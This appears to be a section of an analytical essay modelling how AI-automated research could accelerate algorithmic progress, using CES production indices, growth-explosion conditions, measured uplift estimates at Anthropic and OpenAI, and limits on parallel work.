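The cheapest proposal from Cunningham and colleagues is their survey of research managers about doubling researchers, compute or both. In a CES model, the three answers determine every parameter needed to combine labor and compute. The answer about doubling both gives the parallelization penalty λ. If progress would rise 1.74-fold, for example, λ is 0.8, because 2^0.8 is 1.74. Raising the other two answers to the power 1/λ gives the increases in research input, m_L for labor and m_E for compute, which satisfy

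m_L^ρ + m_E^ρ = 1 + 2^ρ

This equation determines ρ, and therefore σ. The weight γ then follows from either answer.

In practice, the survey would measure γ much better than σ. Suppose managers say that doubling both inputs would double progress, and that doubling either one alone would multiply it by 1.35. The weights are then equal and σ is 0.56. If they say 1.45 instead, the weights are still equal but σ is 1.7. Few managers could confidently tell a 35 percent gain from a 45 percent gain. Asking about ten times the researchers or compute would separate the possible values of σ more clearly, but managers have rarely seen one input grow tenfold while the other stayed the same.

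## What automating labor does to research input under each index

AI systems that take over research could multiply labor far more than tenfold while the stock of chips stays almost constant. The indices give widely different estimates of how much research input would then rise.

### A hundredfold increase in labor

Suppose a lab with 4,000 researchers adds 396,000 equally good AI researchers, so labor L rises 100-fold while experiment compute E stays constant. The table shows the factor by which research input R grows under each index.

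| Index | R with equal weights | R with a compute weight of 2/3 | R with equal weights and 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CES, ρ = −0.4 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| CES, ρ = −0.155 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 13 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 10 | 4.6 | 32 |
| CES, σ = 2.58 | 35 | 20 | 330 |

At ρ = −0.4, for example, 100^(−0.4) is 0.158. Averaging that with 1 for the unchanged compute gives 0.579, and raising 0.579 to the power −2.5 gives 3.9.

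The −0.4 comes from American manufacturing and the −0.155 from the AI Futures Model. That model's own forecast is only about a twofold gain because it shrinks both inputs before combining them. Whitfill and Wu estimated 2.58 using raw compute, and their other estimate is close to zero. Those two estimates cover the table's full range, from no gain to a 35-fold gain.

The rows differ even more in how much additional labor raises R. After the hundredfold rise in labor, a further one percent increase raises R by 0.14 percent at ρ = −0.4, 0.33 percent at ρ = −0.155, 0.5 percent under Cobb-Douglas, and 0.94 percent at σ = 2.58.

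### When growth becomes explosive

Whitfill and Wu ask whether AI researchers could cause explosive growth in algorithmic efficiency A with chips and human staff held constant. Labor is L = H + A·K/c, as before. Once A is large, human labor H is a negligible share of L, so L grows in proportion to A.

The growth rate of A then rises as long as φ + λ·S_L exceeds 1, the condition given earlier, where S_L is labor's output elasticity. In a CES index, S_L is the labor term's share of the sum γE^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ, so the long-run result depends on how that share changes as L grows without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ and S_L both approach zero. If σ is 1, S_L stays at 1−γ. If σ is above 1, L^ρ outgrows the compute term and S_L approaches 1. The table gives the resulting conditions and the long-run value of φ + λ·S_L for three values of φ, with λ at 0.8 and equal weights.

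| Elasticity | Condition for explosive growth | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.4 | φ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ < 1 | φ > 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| σ > 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

If the left side exceeds 1 by a constant amount m, growth is explosive in the strict mathematical sense. The growth rate is proportional to A^m, and A becomes infinite after 1/(m·g₀) years, where g₀ is the starting growth rate. With m at 0.2 and A tripling in the first year (g₀ of 1.1), that takes about 4.5 years, and each doubling of A takes 13 percent less time than the one before. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before then.

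An explosion in A means an explosion in the number of AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu add that the intelligence of these AI researchers also explodes only if intelligence keeps rising without limit as effective training compute grows. All three conditions assume that experiments use raw compute. If better algorithms increase effective experiment compute as much as they increase effective AI labor, the condition for an explosion is φ + λ > 1 at any σ.

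The conditions depend only on whether the elasticity σ is above or below 1, so they are a poor guide to the next few years. Both σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.99 fail the test, but with equal weights, the ceiling on R at σ = 0.99 is 2^99, a 30-digit number too large to limit any lab in practice.

### Large gains below a ceiling

Even with a low ceiling, progress can still speed up for a while, because labor can jump long before more of it stops helping. Suppose A has been tripling every year. On the day AI researchers raise labor 100-fold, the lab stops adding chips, and labor then grows only as A does. The weights are equal, λ is 0.8 and φ is 0.2, so the returns to research effort are 1, as in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues.

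| Index | Growth rate just after the jump, relative to before | Rise in A before the growth rate is back to its old level | Time taken | Time at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES, ρ = −0.4 | 3.0 times | 4.6-fold | 10 months | 17 months |
| CES, ρ = −0.155 | 4.6 times | 14-fold | 15 months | 29 months |
| Cobb-Douglas | 6.3 times | 100-fold | 23 months | 50 months |
| CES, σ = 2.58 | 17 times | No limit | – | – |

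In the first three rows, the growth rate peaks immediately and then declines, because the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than AI labor grows. This happens even under Cobb-Douglas, where R has no ceiling. With σ at 2.58, φ + λ is exactly 1, and the growth rate settles at about 16 times its old level. A higher φ could keep the growth rate climbing for a while after the jump, until labor's share shrank too far.

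A 14-fold gain in 15 months would be a dramatic change, even though it would not count as an explosion under the formal test. The lab would also probably keep buying chips, because more capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more compute, which raises the ceiling.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for an acceleration to run out, unrelated to experiment compute. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each using half of the total compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute use to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Some components also have natural limits. For example, code that runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where results take few resources to check, as in making inference faster, and smaller gains where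 checking takes more, as in designing new model architectures.

### Eight times the code

This section has so far assumed that AI researchers can do every research task. Today's systems do some tasks well and others badly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference. When performance varies by task in this way, labor is itself an index over tasks.

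In July 2026, Kwa used such an index to work out how much coding agents were helping researchers at Anthropic. The company had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and nothing else got faster, a Cobb-Douglas index of coding and other work gives

8^0.5 · 1^0.5 = 2.83

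so each researcher produces 2.83 times as much.

One would expect this answer to depend heavily on whether coding and other work are complements, but it hardly does. Let g be the speedup per hour of coding, M the rise in code output and U the rise in a researcher's total output. If researchers divide their time in the best way, a CES index implies

U = [½·g^(σ−1) + ½]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

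Kwa knew M but not g, and solved for the g that produces eight times the code at each σ.

| σ between coding and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

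If coding and researchers' other work are complements, researchers shift their time away from coding, so only an enormous speedup could have produced eight times the code, and that speedup frees a lot of time for their other work. If they are substitutes, researchers code almost all day, and a modest speedup is enough to produce that much code. The two effects nearly cancel.

They cancel so well because 8 is close to e², or about 7.39, where the first-order effect of σ on U is zero. They will cancel less well as code output grows. If it rose 100-fold, lowering σ from 1 to 0.9 would cut the estimate of U by about 15 percent.

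The table also implies a lower bound on σ between coding and researchers' other work, which is separate from σ between labor and experiments. Kwa thinks it reasonable that coding has become less than 23 times as fast per hour and still takes more than 17 percent of contributors' time, which puts this σ at 0.5 or above. Fixed proportions would rule out an eightfold increase in code, because researchers could at most double their other work and would need only twice as much code to go with it.

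The weaker assumption is that a line of code today is worth as much as an old one. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy, real output has risen only 4.4-fold, not eightfold. Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. It gives 2.33 to 2.66 with the eightfold rise and 1.84 to 2.08 after correcting for wordiness. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thinks the real increase in code may be closer to 2.5-fold, which would lower the simple formula's result from 2.83 to 1.6. A 1.3-fold speedup of work other than coding would instead raise it to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

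These figures cover only labor, but R also depends on experiment compute. With compute held fixed and Greenblatt's labor weight of 0.55, multiplying labor by 2.83 multiplies R by 1.77, and doubling R takes 3.5 times the labor. With a labor weight of 1/3, the same increase in labor multiplies R by only 1.4. At this stage, σ matters less than the labor weight. With equal weights, R is multiplied by 1.59 at σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4), 1.68 under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) and 1.83 at σ = 2.58.

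### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli models how the division of work between people and AI changes as AI improves. The index described earlier combines human labor H with AI labor X, which runs on inference compute, and lets AI do a fraction α of research tasks. Two limits apply to it:

R ≤ H + X and R ≤ H / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

The first limit holds because the index cannot exceed the total amount of labor. The second is the highest value the index can reach, however much AI labor there is, while people still have to do the remaining tasks. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, it is about 6 times H when AI can do half of the tasks and about 370 times H when it can do 90 percent.

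The next table applies the index to a lab with 100 units of AI labor per unit of human labor, then combines the result with a constant amount of experiment compute, giving the two equal weight. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, so the last two columns extend it.

| Tasks AI can do | Effective labor | R under Cobb-Douglas | R at ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
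| 75% | 23 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 68 | 8.3 | 3.7 |
| 99% | 101 | 10 | 3.9 |

A hundredfold supply of AI labor raises research labor, L, a hundredfold only when AI can do nearly all research tasks. But if experiments strongly complement labor, most of the gain in research input comes well before AI can do that much.

For a lasting acceleration, Tadepalli requires both limits to rise quickly enough. Let a one percent rise in A increase the AI labor that each chip supplies by η percent, and shrink the fraction of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. R then eventually grows at the slower of two rates, so both of these conditions must hold:

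λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Fast progress in either efficiency or capability cannot make up for slow progress in the other. If only efficiency improves quickly, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do, and if only capability does, the lab spreads the same AI labor over more tasks and soon has too little for each.

Tadepalli estimates the left sides from growth rates. Efficiency on a given set of tasks grows about 2.5-fold a year (a rate of 0.92), an estimate based mainly on the falling price of running open models that reach a given score on science questions. Research labor grows about 2.4-fold a year (0.86). Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.07, barely above the threshold.

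For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software rather than compute. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli infers that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. The result is 3.45, far above the threshold, but it depends on research tasks varying in length the way METR's test tasks do.

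When Tadepalli varied all the inputs over their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations, and only the capability condition held in another 37 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability. Efficiency growth alone accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty, and estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

The result also assumes that experiments don't limit research. Suppose experiment compute has half the weight in a Cobb-Douglas index and has been tripling every year. Past research input then grew faster (0.98), and only half of the returns remain when chips stay constant. The efficiency figure falls from 1.07 to 0.47, and the capability figure falls from 3.45 to 1.5. Even at the top of Tadepalli's range, where efficiency grows 7.5-fold a year, the efficiency figure would be 1.03.

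### Measured speedups at Anthropic

The newest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount. They found that Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates from other reasonable methods ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

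METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders cannot check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the increase in research labor from the doubled pace of capabilities progress. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. If compute keeps its old growth rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total pace if the two contributed equally before, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms contributed two thirds. To allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. With equal Cobb-Douglas weights on labor and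 experiments, labor increases by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.

That inversion depends on the choice of index far more than the forward calculation did. The table repeats the inversion for other indices and, like Cotra's version, sets λ to 1.

| Index | Labor needed for algorithms to improve twice as fast | Three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| CES, σ = 2.58, equal weights | 3.2 times | 5.8 times |
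| Cobb-Douglas, equal weights | 4 times | 9 times |
| CES, ρ = −0.155, equal weights | 4.4 times | 11 times |
| CES, ρ = −0.4, equal weights | 5.2 times | 22 times |
| Cobb-Douglas, compute weight 2/3 | 8 times | 27 times |
| CES, ρ = −0.4, compute weight 2/3 | 26 times | Impossible |

Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times, because faster progress also uses up easy discoveries faster, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times. That figure is consistent with several rows, so it doesn't determine σ, but it counts against the last row, where even 26 times the labor would only double the pace of algorithmic progress. The staff's figure is also weaker evidence than a measurement would be. In the METR trial of early 2025, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent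 slower.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. That observation is also consistent with a ceiling well above the current level. For example, at ρ = −0.4 with equal weights, doubling R still leaves it at about a third of its maximum.

### The 15 percent threshold

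A doubled pace does not mean that the acceleration could sustain itself, because Anthropic's chips and staff were growing at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much extra research input each improvement in AI would have to bring if nothing else grew. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(returns to research effort) × (rise in R per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of ln A) > 1

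The returns are 1 in the calibration. The last factor is about 6.5 when measured in points on Epoch AI's index. This estimate comes from the relationship between scores and training compute, and it assumes that better algorithms raise scores just as more compute does. The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point.

Tripling A adds about 7 points to a model's score. With returns of 1, it also makes further progress hard enough that R has to triple to maintain the growth rate. The 7-point gain therefore has to triple R, which means each point has to raise R by about 15 percent, compounded continuously.

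Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a gain of 9 percent per point, which comes from spreading the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's engineers reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When the older model came out, studies had not yet established that AI made engineers faster. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure an overestimate, and it describes people's work rather than research input as a whole. If labor has half the weight, R only doubled, and the gain is a little over 4 percent per point.

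The 12-fold uplift does not clearly change this result. The fourfold figure comes from an Anthropic survey dated March 2026, about seven or eight months before Cotra's article. Frontier models had been gaining about 15 points a year, so at 1.9 times that pace Anthropic's models would have gained roughly 18 points between the two. An increase from fourfold to 12-fold over 18 points is 6 percent per point, before any discount for experiment compute. This comparison is crude because it compares a survey with informal remarks and treats Anthropic's index as equivalent to Epoch AI's. But on these numbers, AI can double the pace of progress and still not sustain the acceleration without more chips.

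### AI researchers and experiments share chips

The calculations above hold experiment compute constant while AI labor grows, but the AI researchers also need chips. OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to roughly 850,000 H100s. If each of the 396,000 AI researchers in the first example ran on one H100, they would use nearly half of that compute.

| Index, equal weights | R with 100 times the labor | R if experiments also lose half their chips |
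|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 1 | 0.5 |
| CES, ρ = −0.4 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| CES, ρ = −0.155 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 10 | 7.1 |
| CES, σ = 2.58 | 35 | 34 |

A lab would not choose this split if it hurt research. When chips supply all the labor, the best split gives AI researchers a fraction of the chips equal to labor's output elasticity, because the last chip adds the same amount to R in either use. Suppose the best split is half and half at first, and better algorithms then let each chip run 100 times as many AI researchers. Under Cobb-Douglas, the split stays the same. At ρ = −0.4, the AI researchers' fraction falls to 21 percent, which frees chips for experiments. At σ = 2.58, it rises above 99 percent. It would be strange for a lab to run almost no experiments, which is a reason to doubt that such a high elasticity of substitution applies far from today's mix of inputs.

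Udinmwen reports that a single OpenAI researcher's bill for agents can already reach $23,000 a day. That would rent 350 H100s around the clock at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour each, but the agents probably use fewer chips if the bill is based on the prices that outside customers pay.

### Better judgment

Adding up researchers also treats quantity as a substitute for quality. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. An index that counts only units of labor implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Radford.

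Better judgment may raise the value of each experiment instead of adding to the number of researchers, so the AI Futures Model multiplies its whole index by research taste. Tadepalli's model counts an AI system that chooses research directions better than any person only as more efficient at that task, and so leaves out acceleration from superhuman judgment.

Making researchers faster differs in a similar way from adding more of them, though neither makes a training run finish sooner. Cotra describes a tenfold uplift as researchers living through ten days for each day outside, which is worth more than giving each of them a team of ten, because nobody has to divide the work or wait for colleagues. An index that treats the two as the same amount of L understates the effect of faster researchers or overstates the effect of additional ones.

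### Limits on parallel work

The parallelization penalty λ makes extra research input less effective, but R^λ still grows without limit as R does. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this unlimited growth implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in several rounds.

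Trammell therefore adds another quantity, parallelization technology, which determines how much research input can usefully work at once. In the notation used here, with P for that limit, the equation becomes roughly

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · min(R, P)^λ

This ceiling differs from the one in a CES index with complements, which rises with more chips. Once R exceeds P, neither more chips nor more researchers speed up progress. Progress speeds up only with better ways of dividing and combining the work, such as software that coordinates teams of agents, or with faster chips that shorten each experiment. If a project needs six training runs of two weeks each, and each run depends on the result of the last, it takes 12 weeks in a lab of any size.

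What happens after full automation depends on how quickly P rises. If P keeps up with research input, the usual conditions for an explosion apply. If P grows more slowly than research input but faster than technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If P grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. In Trammell's model, the usual conditions are therefore necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

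AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately. Trammell expects a large one-time rise in the number of researchers who can work together productively. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a smaller, more varied team.

Hardly anyone has studied how quickly P rises. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training. The point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work would show where the limit is, and repeating the test with better coordination software would show how fast that limit moves.
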